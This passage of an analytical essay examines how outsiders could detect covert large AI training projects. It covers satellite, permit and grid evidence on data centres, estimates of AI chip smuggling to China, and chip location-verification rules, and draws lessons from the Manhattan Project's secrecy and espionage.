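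| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 assumed to take as long as Building 3 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

The power figures are well supported. Epoch AI thinks Building 1 holds about 50,000 Nvidia chips, which Nvidia rates at 1,200 watts each. Multiplying by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment gives 104 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by 1.4 for cooling and other losses gives a total of 146 MW. Epoch AI's six sources for each building's total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. A later statement by Oracle implies 103 MW of IT power per building, close to the 104 MW estimate.

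The dates are less certain. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above in March 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that they were running from 1 April. Then Oracle said that only 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI moved the date to late May, according to its *Changelog*. A finished building may not have its servers yet. The final step in the table, which takes the site past a million H100e, is a projection from the pace of earlier buildings, and Oracle has given no date for it.

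In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of total facility power in July 2026, and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana to do so in January 2026. At 147 MW per building Abilene needed seven buildings, so it got there around November, four months late. New Carlisle probably passed 1 GW in March, two months late. At both sites about 16 months passed between the first land clearing and the first working building, so these errors are small compared with the warning time. Some projects give less warning. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, put its first Colossus computer into a disused appliance factory in Memphis and had it running within months.

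### Permits, grid data and heat

The cooling model is hard to apply to New Carlisle because Amazon cools the site with outside air and the buildings have no obvious external cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies instead on roofs, backup generators, air-quality permits and public statements. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. By that rule, seven buildings were running by June 2025. In October the head of Amazon's cloud business said the site had about 500,000 chips in operation, which is consistent with that estimate. Epoch AI now puts the site at 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e. Its 18 large buildings are easy to see in satellite images, but the power estimate would be much weaker without the permits. Epoch AI expects cooling with outside air to become less practical as chips are packed more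 densely.

American data centres normally need air-quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The applications list the generators and sometimes include blueprints and the owner's name. Total generator capacity is a rough guide to a site's peak load, although the largest sites increasingly install too little backup to cover it. Unlike images, permits can also reveal planned construction. One filed for New Carlisle in May 2026 points to 14 more buildings and about 2.3 GW of total power.

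But operators will probably build only half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and half of those will reach their planned capacity, according to *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) by Uptime Institute, an advisory firm for the data-centre industry. So adding up announcements would overestimate the power in use about fourfold.

Power companies are another source. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite image marking an 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW substation for the Colossus site. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists inferred from size alone that a third substation would supply another 150 MW, which matched the utility's statements. Images can also contradict official records. According to the Federation, aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although the company had been offered permits for 15. The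 company began removing the extra turbines after complaints.

Grid data reveals less about a site that generates its own electricity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest proposals in the first half of 2026 still planned to run entirely off the grid. A private power station is itself a large object, but it may not be where an analyst is looking. For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, the company installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, as Epoch AI noted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

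Permits, substations and fans all indicate capacity, whereas heat could show whether a site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this purpose. The satellite company SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026, with thermal pixels of 3.5 metres, compared with 120 metres for the Landsat-5 images that Bernstein used to study uranium plants. The Federation expects data halls, chillers and substations to be visible at the finer resolution, but describes this as a subject for further research. An outsider could not use any of these sources to determine whether the chips were training a model or serving users, because that takes measurements inside the site.

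### How much the database misses

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database held 13 sites at its launch in November 2025, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Its coverage was 44% across 86 sites in September 2026 and an estimated 46% on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The 99 sites now listed have 15.7 GW of IT power and could draw 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads, according to Epoch AI. New York City's peak demand is 11 GW.

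The other 54% of the world's AI compute isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and it includes a US site only if it should reach roughly 100 MW. The 54% also includes sites the researchers haven't got to yet and sites they couldn't find, and nobody knows how large each group is. Epoch's coverage is therefore a poor measure of how likely an outsider is to notice a given project.

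Epoch AI says that sites below about 100 MW are harder to find, and that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. News organisations write about them less, and an operator can put one inside an existing building in a city or industrial district, where it may have none of the usual features. This supports the view that larger sites are easier to detect, although Epoch AI also looks harder for large sites, which exaggerates the difference. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs 42 MW, well under 100 MW.

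### The growth of the largest sites

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues measured growth among the ten leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to March 2025. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both rose by a factor of 1.6 a year, so total performance doubled about every nine months. Performance per watt rose more slowly, by a factor of 1.34 a year, so power requirements doubled about every 13 months. The highest power requirement among these systems rose from 13 MW in January 2019 to about 300 MW in March 2025.

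More recent growth looks faster. Epoch AI finds that the single-site power record doubles every ten months, and that the compute record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Power therefore grows 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, a gap consistent with the estimated 40% annual gain in hardware efficiency. The difference from the older study may be partly due to method, since Epoch AI tracks only the record holder and not the top ten. The current record holder is Colossus 2, with an estimated 1,246 MW of IT power and 1,475,000 H100e.

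The power of the largest data centre may not keep doubling every ten months. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,260 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the doubling continued from Colossus 2's level, the largest site would exceed 4,000 MW by then. A developer would have to start or expand a site soon to match that, and developers may prefer several large sites to a single larger one.

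The footprint of the leading site has grown roughly a hundredfold since 2019. Training runs take up only part of it. Pilz and colleagues found that the biggest company-owned supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed. Project Rainier is the group of Amazon sites that includes New Carlisle. Semafor reports that Anthropic uses most of the chips there to answer users' requests, and uses some of them for training in the evenings. The article also named a previously unreported location in Pennsylvania.

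### Horinger: the method in China

Epoch AI cites no building or air-quality permits for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which makes it a useful test of what satellite images can show on their own. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the north zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with an estimated 286 MW of IT capacity.

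The images also gave some evidence of activity. One showed water vapour above a cooling tower. Another showed coloured ghost images around several fans, a sign that they were spinning, because this kind of satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these clues, along with parked cars, to date the first building to June 2025 and the third to August 2026. Land clearing began in October 2023, so the first building took about 20 months.

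To estimate compute, the researchers first multiplied capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the district. This gives about 170 MW for the three buildings now running. They then inferred which chips were installed from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming a four-month delay before installation, and estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100e, so the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

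The method worked well for finding which buildings mattered and when they opened. It worked much less well for estimating compute, where the top of the interval is nearly four times the bottom, and no outsider has the chip count to check the estimate against. Excluding the north zone also relied on a judgement about design. The same rule would have ruled out New Carlisle, the second-largest AI data centre in the world, but it is safer at Horinger because it compares similar buildings on one owner's campus.

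The researchers also had sources besides images. An official ceremony marked the start of construction, Huawei's documents described the servers, and the local government announced that Building 2 had passed a completion check. Horinger therefore shows that analysts can manage without online permits, but it offers little evidence about sites whose owners want to keep them secret.

Power is also a poor guide to compute when sites use different chips, as Epoch AI's estimates for five sites show.

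| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW | Listed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | OpenAI |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 | Possibly ByteDance |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 | None |

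Abilene gets about 2.6 times as much compute from each megawatt as Horinger. An observer who assumed Horinger used American chips would overestimate its compute by that factor.

Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data-centre regions and judged that only two other sites, VNET Bayin Ulanqab and one at Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their conclusion covers only the sites they could find. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about 1 GW for the AI developer DeepSeek, which might begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg got the information from people familiar with the project, not from DeepSeek. The leak told outsiders about the site at least a year before satellite analysts could have measured a running building there.

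### Knowing the building but not the user

Epoch AI published a list of 56 sites in June 2026. Eleven had no named user, not counting sites that Google owns and presumably uses itself, and six of those 11 had no named chip owner either. The location, size and schedule were still public for one of the six, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, which was on course to become the largest AI data centre in the world in November 2027, with 3.5 million H100 equivalents.

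One in five is probably an underestimate, because some of the named users are guesses. The June list gives Anthropic as the user of Amazon's Mississippi site, but Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* labels this speculative. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as only a possible owner and user of the site's chips. Users can also change during construction. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to expand at Abilene to 2.1 GW but then decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site.

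Insiders can correct mistakes that images would not reveal. Epoch AI had included six buildings in its estimate for Meta's Prometheus until an industry expert explained that five ran Meta's ordinary services and the sixth, a tent, was not for AI. The estimate for the finished site fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

### Sites that nobody tried to hide

The evidence suggests that larger commercial data centres are easier to see than smaller ones at any one date, and that the footprint of the leading site keeps growing. But owners also have strong reasons to publicise these sites, because they need investors, customers and local approval, and some exaggerate. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW site at Ajman were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. According to the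 Federation, the steel was only nearing completion around August.

An owner who wanted secrecy would cut off most of the leads Epoch AI uses to find data centres. Without those leads, someone searching a whole country would have to rely on satellite images, in which a data centre may look like a warehouse. The site would still use a gigawatt of electricity and give off heat, which would be hard to conceal. Intelligence agencies also have informants and better satellites than a research group does. Epoch AI's catalogue covers commercial sites, so it can't show how far these advantages would make up for the missing leads.

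The catalogue includes who rents the computers, but Epoch AI notes that companies often keep these arrangements secret. The records of who rents them have some of the catalogue's largest gaps, even for sites where analysts have counted the cooling fans.

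## Chips smuggled to China: what purchases reveal and what they miss

Chip purchases are a more promising way to detect AI projects than permits or satellite images, because even an owner who avoids publicity has to buy chips from someone. Few companies design advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them. The designers report revenue to investors, which helps outsiders estimate how many chips exist. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes a public dataset that tracks shipments from the major designers. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, had shipped about 800,000 of them in one quarter, equal in computing power to 2 million Nvidia H100s.

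The chips are also expensive. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China, lists two cases in which H100s cost about $25,000 each. At that price, the 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would cost $800 million, and a payment that large leaves records with banks, server makers and shippers. Inspectors can also use serial numbers to check the servers in a building against the invoice. Chip accounting is a similar check on a worldwide scale, comparing the chips known to have been made with those that can be located.

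Smuggling is a good test of this signature because smugglers have to hide it. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in October 2023. That month the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that smuggling should be expected. In April 2025 the government also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. According to the Financial Times, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months.

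### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China and 3% of the world's.

Direct evidence from indictments and investigative reporting covers nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for about 90% of that. In the first, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, and Epoch AI puts the servers involved at about 141,000 H100e. In the second, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100e. Ten smaller cases, the smallest involving a student with six chips, make up the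 remaining 30,000 or so.

Most of these allegations remain unproven in court, and a chip missing from a warehouse in Malaysia may never have gone to China. But the list omits cases that never became public. Epoch AI tried to correct for both problems. It made two separate estimates because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then be sold in China.

The first estimate starts from the diverted chips, and a rough version of the calculation shows why it is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The midpoints of both ranges plus the smaller cases come to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate, which leaves roughly 150,000. The last step is to divide that number by the share of all smuggling that anyone has detected.

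| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |
| 60% | 250,000 H100e |
| 25% | 600,000 H100e |
| 10% | 1,500,000 H100e |

The full model gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the spread comes from the assumed detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10–80% for that rate (one of its footnotes says 10–60%), guided partly by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It chose a higher rate than the one for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace the earlier deals.

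The second estimate starts from the Chinese market, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each one sells in a year, assuming 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to roughly 145,000. Its full model gives 169,000 chips for that year. Over both years, the resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

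Epoch AI then averages simulated results from the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion. As it points out, averaging narrows the range. That narrowing would be fully justified only if the estimates were independent, but five of the twelve cases appear in both, and both rely on what journalists found. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than fivefold. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, which is a slightly stronger claim than an interval starting at 290,000 can support.

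Other published estimates are similar but add little confirmation because they are not independent. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on that work, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS figure to reach a total of 452,000 H100e.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the Supermicro case's price per unit of compute, the $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to about 180,000 H100e. Countries' trade figures also differ for reasons other than smuggling, and some of these servers may be the ones in the indictment, so the gap is evidence for the scale of the known cases but does not add to the total.

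### How the cases came to light

The Supermicro case involved about $2.5 billion of servers, but the size of the orders did not expose it quickly. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Supermicro co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker had a company in South-East Asia place the orders as if it were the final customer. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in April and May 2025. Supermicro is not a defendant.

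When the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, the group allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse. They allegedly reused some for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. According to the Department of Justice, surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. An inspector can therefore learn little from a serial-number sticker without also switching the machine on.

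Agents made two arrests on 19 March 2026, ten months after the spring shipments and at least a year after the first purchases (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department had already put a hold on shipments to the buyer, according to Epoch AI, but the public learned of the scheme only from the indictment. Fortune also reports that a broker sent the co-founder a notice of other smuggling arrests in August 2025, and that the group allegedly carried on afterward.

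According to Quartz, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of chips being diverted and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. A Commerce Department official told lawmakers that diversion was a fact, and Huang acknowledged the smuggling before a Senate committee on 3 December 2026. Servers that heavy are hard to move unnoticed, but the smugglers shipped them as ordinary freight, with false documents that hid only who would use them.

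Large orders attract more checks. One broker's order for a Chinese appliance company, worth about $120 million, was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff. Smaller dealers were exposed because, in looking for customers, they spoke to people who turned out to be journalists. A buyer who arranges its own imports and never advertises would escape that kind of reporting. Epoch AI's estimate for this group is little more than a guess.

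In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered at high risk of diversion. A tracker can show where one crate went, which is much stronger evidence than an invoice, but someone has to suspect the shipment first.

### Location checks in December 2026

If chips could report their own location, inspectors would not have to rely on labels or their own suspicions. The main method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. A late reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip cannot reply faster than the signal travels.

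Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, the distinction export enforcement needs, but not to tell one data centre from its neighbour. The method also does not show who is using the chip, and a well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted.

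On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and communication delays. Nvidia will also continue its inspections at customers' sites. But Nvidia gave no start date and did not say which chips the requirement covers, and Voltgrid News reports that the signed self-reporting works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

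Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 chips. If those chips are as powerful on average as the ones missing at Megaspeed, their combined computing power is about 220,000 H100e, or roughly 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The requirement will raise that share, but only among customers who agree to run the software, so the main sign of a smuggler's chips will be that they are missing from the records.

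Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

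*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add a version of the act to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a security mechanism that can show whether they have been diverted. The mechanism could be a timed signal, a periodic inspection or a signed statement from a trusted American company. The department could not require physical changes to the chips for location checks, or a remote off switch. It could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would be the closest thing yet to official chip accounting.

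That record would have large gaps, because the rules would not apply to chips inside the United States, including those at Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Stargate Abilene. The requirement would also take effect only when someone exports or transfers a chip, which is too late for the hundreds of thousands of H100e already smuggled. That scope makes sense for a law against smuggling, but a treaty that limited AI development everywhere would also need to count chips in the United States.

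The act looks likely to pass. On 3 December Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of those two would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but this one was not yet law on 4 December. Beijing had objected in July that the measures threatened global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

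None of this would expose a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia and keeps them there. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed them at the time. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules on remote access that also require export licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that enforcement also needs a scheme for identifying customers. Even a perfect record of where chips are would not identify who uses them. Ownership can also be unclear for chips inside China, and analysts still dispute how many the AI developer DeepSeek has.

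### Chips made in China

American sales records and tracking software also don't cover the chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. So far this output is small by world standards. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and two million in 2026. Even on those assumptions, Huawei's output would have only about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026. At the highest public estimate, the 2025 figure would be about 2.5%.

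For someone trying to account for every chip, though, a few per cent is a lot. Outsiders can estimate Huawei's total production, but they have no sales records to compare it with and no inspectors at customers' sites. The estimate of compute at Huawei's Horinger campus alone is uncertain by a factor of nearly four. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not cover this gap, because chips made in China don't have to be smuggled in.

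### The missing one per cent

Suppose monitors located 99% of the world's AI chips, a much larger share than anyone has located so far. Epoch AI's figure of 3% for the smuggled share implies a world stock of roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the missing 1% would be 200,000 H100e. At 40% utilisation, those chips would together perform about 8 × 10^19 useful operations a second and complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks. A run ten times larger would take about five months.

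The Supermicro servers, the largest alleged diversion on record, amount to 141,000 H100e, or 0.7% of the stock. An accounting system that was 99% complete could therefore have missed all of them.

Some of the missing chips would be broken or in warehouses, and others would be spread among many small owners, because smugglers sell to whoever pays and many of the Chinese dealers handle only dozens of chips a month. A covert developer would have to gather enough of the missing chips and connect them. Running 200,000 H100s at one site would draw about 260 MW. So 200,000 is the most that one project could hide from this accounting, provided that the estimate of the total stock is right. If that estimate is 2% too low, there are 400,000 more chips that the accounting leaves out.

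The missing amount grows with the stock. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the whole stock grows at that rate and monitors keep locating 99% of it, the missing 1% develops like this:

| Year | World stock | Missing 1% | Time for a 10^26 run | Time for a 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 million H100e | 200,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
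| One year later | 50 million | 500,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| Two years later | 125 million | 1,250,000 | 2 days | 23 days |

To keep the missing amount at 200,000, monitors would have to locate 99.6% of the chips after one year and 99.84% after two. Serial numbers make that possible in principle. Monitors can count chips exactly, whereas inspectors at a uranium plant have to weigh and sample a gas, so their measurement errors grow with the amount that passes through. In practice, the errors in chip accounting come from false documents and customers who refuse inspection, and those could easily grow with sales. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling grew from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, although it attributes part of the increase to tighter export controls.

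The growing number of chips that monitors miss matters less for watching the leading developers, whose projects grow too. But a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would become harder to enforce every year, even if monitors got no worse at finding chips.

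## Staff, publications and silence: the Manhattan Project and AI laboratories

A developer who collected enough missing chips would still need people to turn them into an AI model, and people talk, change jobs and publish papers. They could reveal a project even if better chips and training methods had reduced the hardware it needed. The Manhattan Project is the obvious test. Germany never identified it despite its enormous size, but the Soviet Union soon had agents inside it.

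### Half a million workers and one per cent of the electricity

In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) traced the employment figures to a once-secret personnel report. The project peaked at 125,310 employees in mid-1944, and less than two years earlier it had existed mainly on paper. Turnover was high. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, about 20% of construction workers left every month. Wellerstein estimates that the project had employed about 485,000 people by August 1945, or roughly 0.4% of Americans. Few of them knew what they were building. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand staff at most.

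In August 1945, its peak month, Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of the electricity generated in the United States. The physicist Cameron Reed calculated this share from wartime records in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. Oak Ridge used about 200 million kWh that month, an average of 269 MW, while the country generated about 22.7 billion kWh a month. The best-known figure, a seventh, is wrong. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project's day-to-day work, gave it in 1987, and it still appears on the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*, a sign at the site. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the regional utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, since Oak Ridge's full capacity of 310 MW was about an eighth of the utility's.

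Kemp's comparison of the Oak Ridge diffusion plant with Detroit also seems to overstate the plant's electricity use during the war years. If Detroit's 1.6 million people used electricity at the national average rate, the city drew about 360 MW, more than all of Oak Ridge.

Even at 0.9%, Oak Ridge took a larger share of the country's electricity than any AI site does now. Colossus 2 uses several times as much power as Oak Ridge did, but that is only around 0.3% of American generation, including cooling. Germany could not exploit Oak Ridge's power signature because it had no satellites and its reconnaissance aircraft could not reach Tennessee.

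### What Germany and Japan knew

After the war in Europe ended, the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the transcripts to work out what had reached Germany. Two days before the bombing of Hiroshima, Walther Gerlach, an administrator of the German programme, said he had told a British officer that the scientists had known "absolutely nothing" about enemy uranium research. When the scientists heard about the bombing, most of those who spoke refused to believe it.

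The transcripts are imperfect evidence, because the scientists may have suspected they were being recorded and some said very little. They also show that fragments of information reached Germany. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known physicist, had a contact in Switzerland who reported a new American heavy-water plant, and the Manhattan Project built several such plants. Heisenberg also recalled an official asking him in 1944 about a rumour that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden.

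The strongest evidence of German ignorance is a list of questions that Germany sent in early 1945 to one of its agents in the United States, whose radio station the FBI was secretly controlling. Germany asked where the Americans were making heavy water, which laboratories used large quantities of uranium, and how they shielded their staff from neutrons, but nothing about enrichment. By then the reactors at Hanford, which used graphite instead of heavy water, were already making plutonium. Wellerstein thinks the questions came from someone trying to build a reactor, not from someone looking for a bomb project.

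Germany had opportunities to learn about the project. According to FBI Studies (2014), investigators recorded 1,500 leaks, 200 acts of sabotage and 100 confirmed cases of espionage between 1943 and 1945. The sabotage figure is doubtful, since *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, reports no definite case of sabotage by enemy agents. It also reports that wartime investigators found no Axis espionage against the project. Most of the leaks they traced came from carelessness or ignorance. Germany had few agents free to collect leaked information, and its scientists had little reason to look for it because they assumed they were ahead.

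Japan came closer to detecting the Manhattan Project, but misjudged its scale and speed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016) describes a naval committee that met between July 1942 and March 1943 and concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb. The committee also thought that no country could finish one during the war, and it disbanded.

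### What Soviet agents learned

Unlike Germany, the Soviet Union had Americans willing to help it. In March 1942, after dinner in New York, the chemist Clarence Hiskey told an old friend that he was working on a radioactive bomb, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. The friend was a courier for Soviet intelligence, and his report reached Moscow. Soviet agents had also obtained a secret British study, the Maud Report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible.

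American counterintelligence did find some of the spying. By February 1943 it knew that employees of the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet consulate, and in April 1944 the FBI discovered a Soviet agent with sources in the Chicago laboratory. But the Army's investigators did not learn of the most damaging espionage, at Los Alamos, until late summer 1945, when the war was over. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the sources there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

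Soviet espionage on the Manhattan Project is good evidence that insiders can reveal things that buildings and power lines would not. A few well-placed people mattered far more than the hundreds of thousands on the payroll. But insiders can also mislead. Lavrenty Beria, the chief of the Soviet secret police, feared that the British material was planted, and Soviet physicists rechecked Fuchs's description of the bomb because they could not be sure of it.

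### Flerov and the missing papers

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, reached the same conclusion without any secret source. In 1940 he had helped to discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. While serving in the military he kept up with foreign journals, and he noticed that articles on uranium, once regular, had disappeared. Nobody was even citing his own discovery. He concluded that foreign governments had made the subject secret because they were building a bomb. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he wrote a series of letters to scientists and officials in 1941 and 1942, and one to Stalin.

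Flyorov's letter to Stalin probably deserves less credit for starting the Soviet bomb programme than the Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) gives it. A 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books dates the letter to April 1942 and notes that the Maud Report had also reached Moscow, so nobody can tell whether the letter alone would have made a difference. The order to resume research came that September and required only a feasibility report by the following April.

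Flerov was right about why the papers had stopped. Refugee physicists in the United States had proposed withholding fission research in 1939, and a committee formed in April 1940 persuaded most scientists to do so. The American effort was then still a modest research programme, two years away from being taken over by the Army. Even at that stage, the gap in the journals revealed a decision to keep the subject secret, but it gave no information about the size, location or progress of the work.

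The same inference could easily have been wrong. The Soviet Union suspended its nuclear research in 1941 because its physicists had other war work, so Soviet journals would also have stopped publishing on the subject, even though there was no bomb project. Otto Hahn, who had co-discovered fission, remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had published nothing on it since January 1940. He seems to have understood what this meant only after Hiroshima. Flerov had an advantage because he was an expert in a small field and was waiting for replies to his own paper.

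AI developers have given up much of the openness that made his reasoning possible. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its hardware and the compute used to train it. Commercial rivalry is enough to explain that, so silence from a company that already publishes little is weak evidence of a secret project. Silence from DeepSeek would be stronger evidence, because the company described its training methods in detail when it released its V3 and R1 models. Outsiders would notice if its researchers stopped publishing, but they could not easily tell whether the reason was government secrecy or commercial secrecy.

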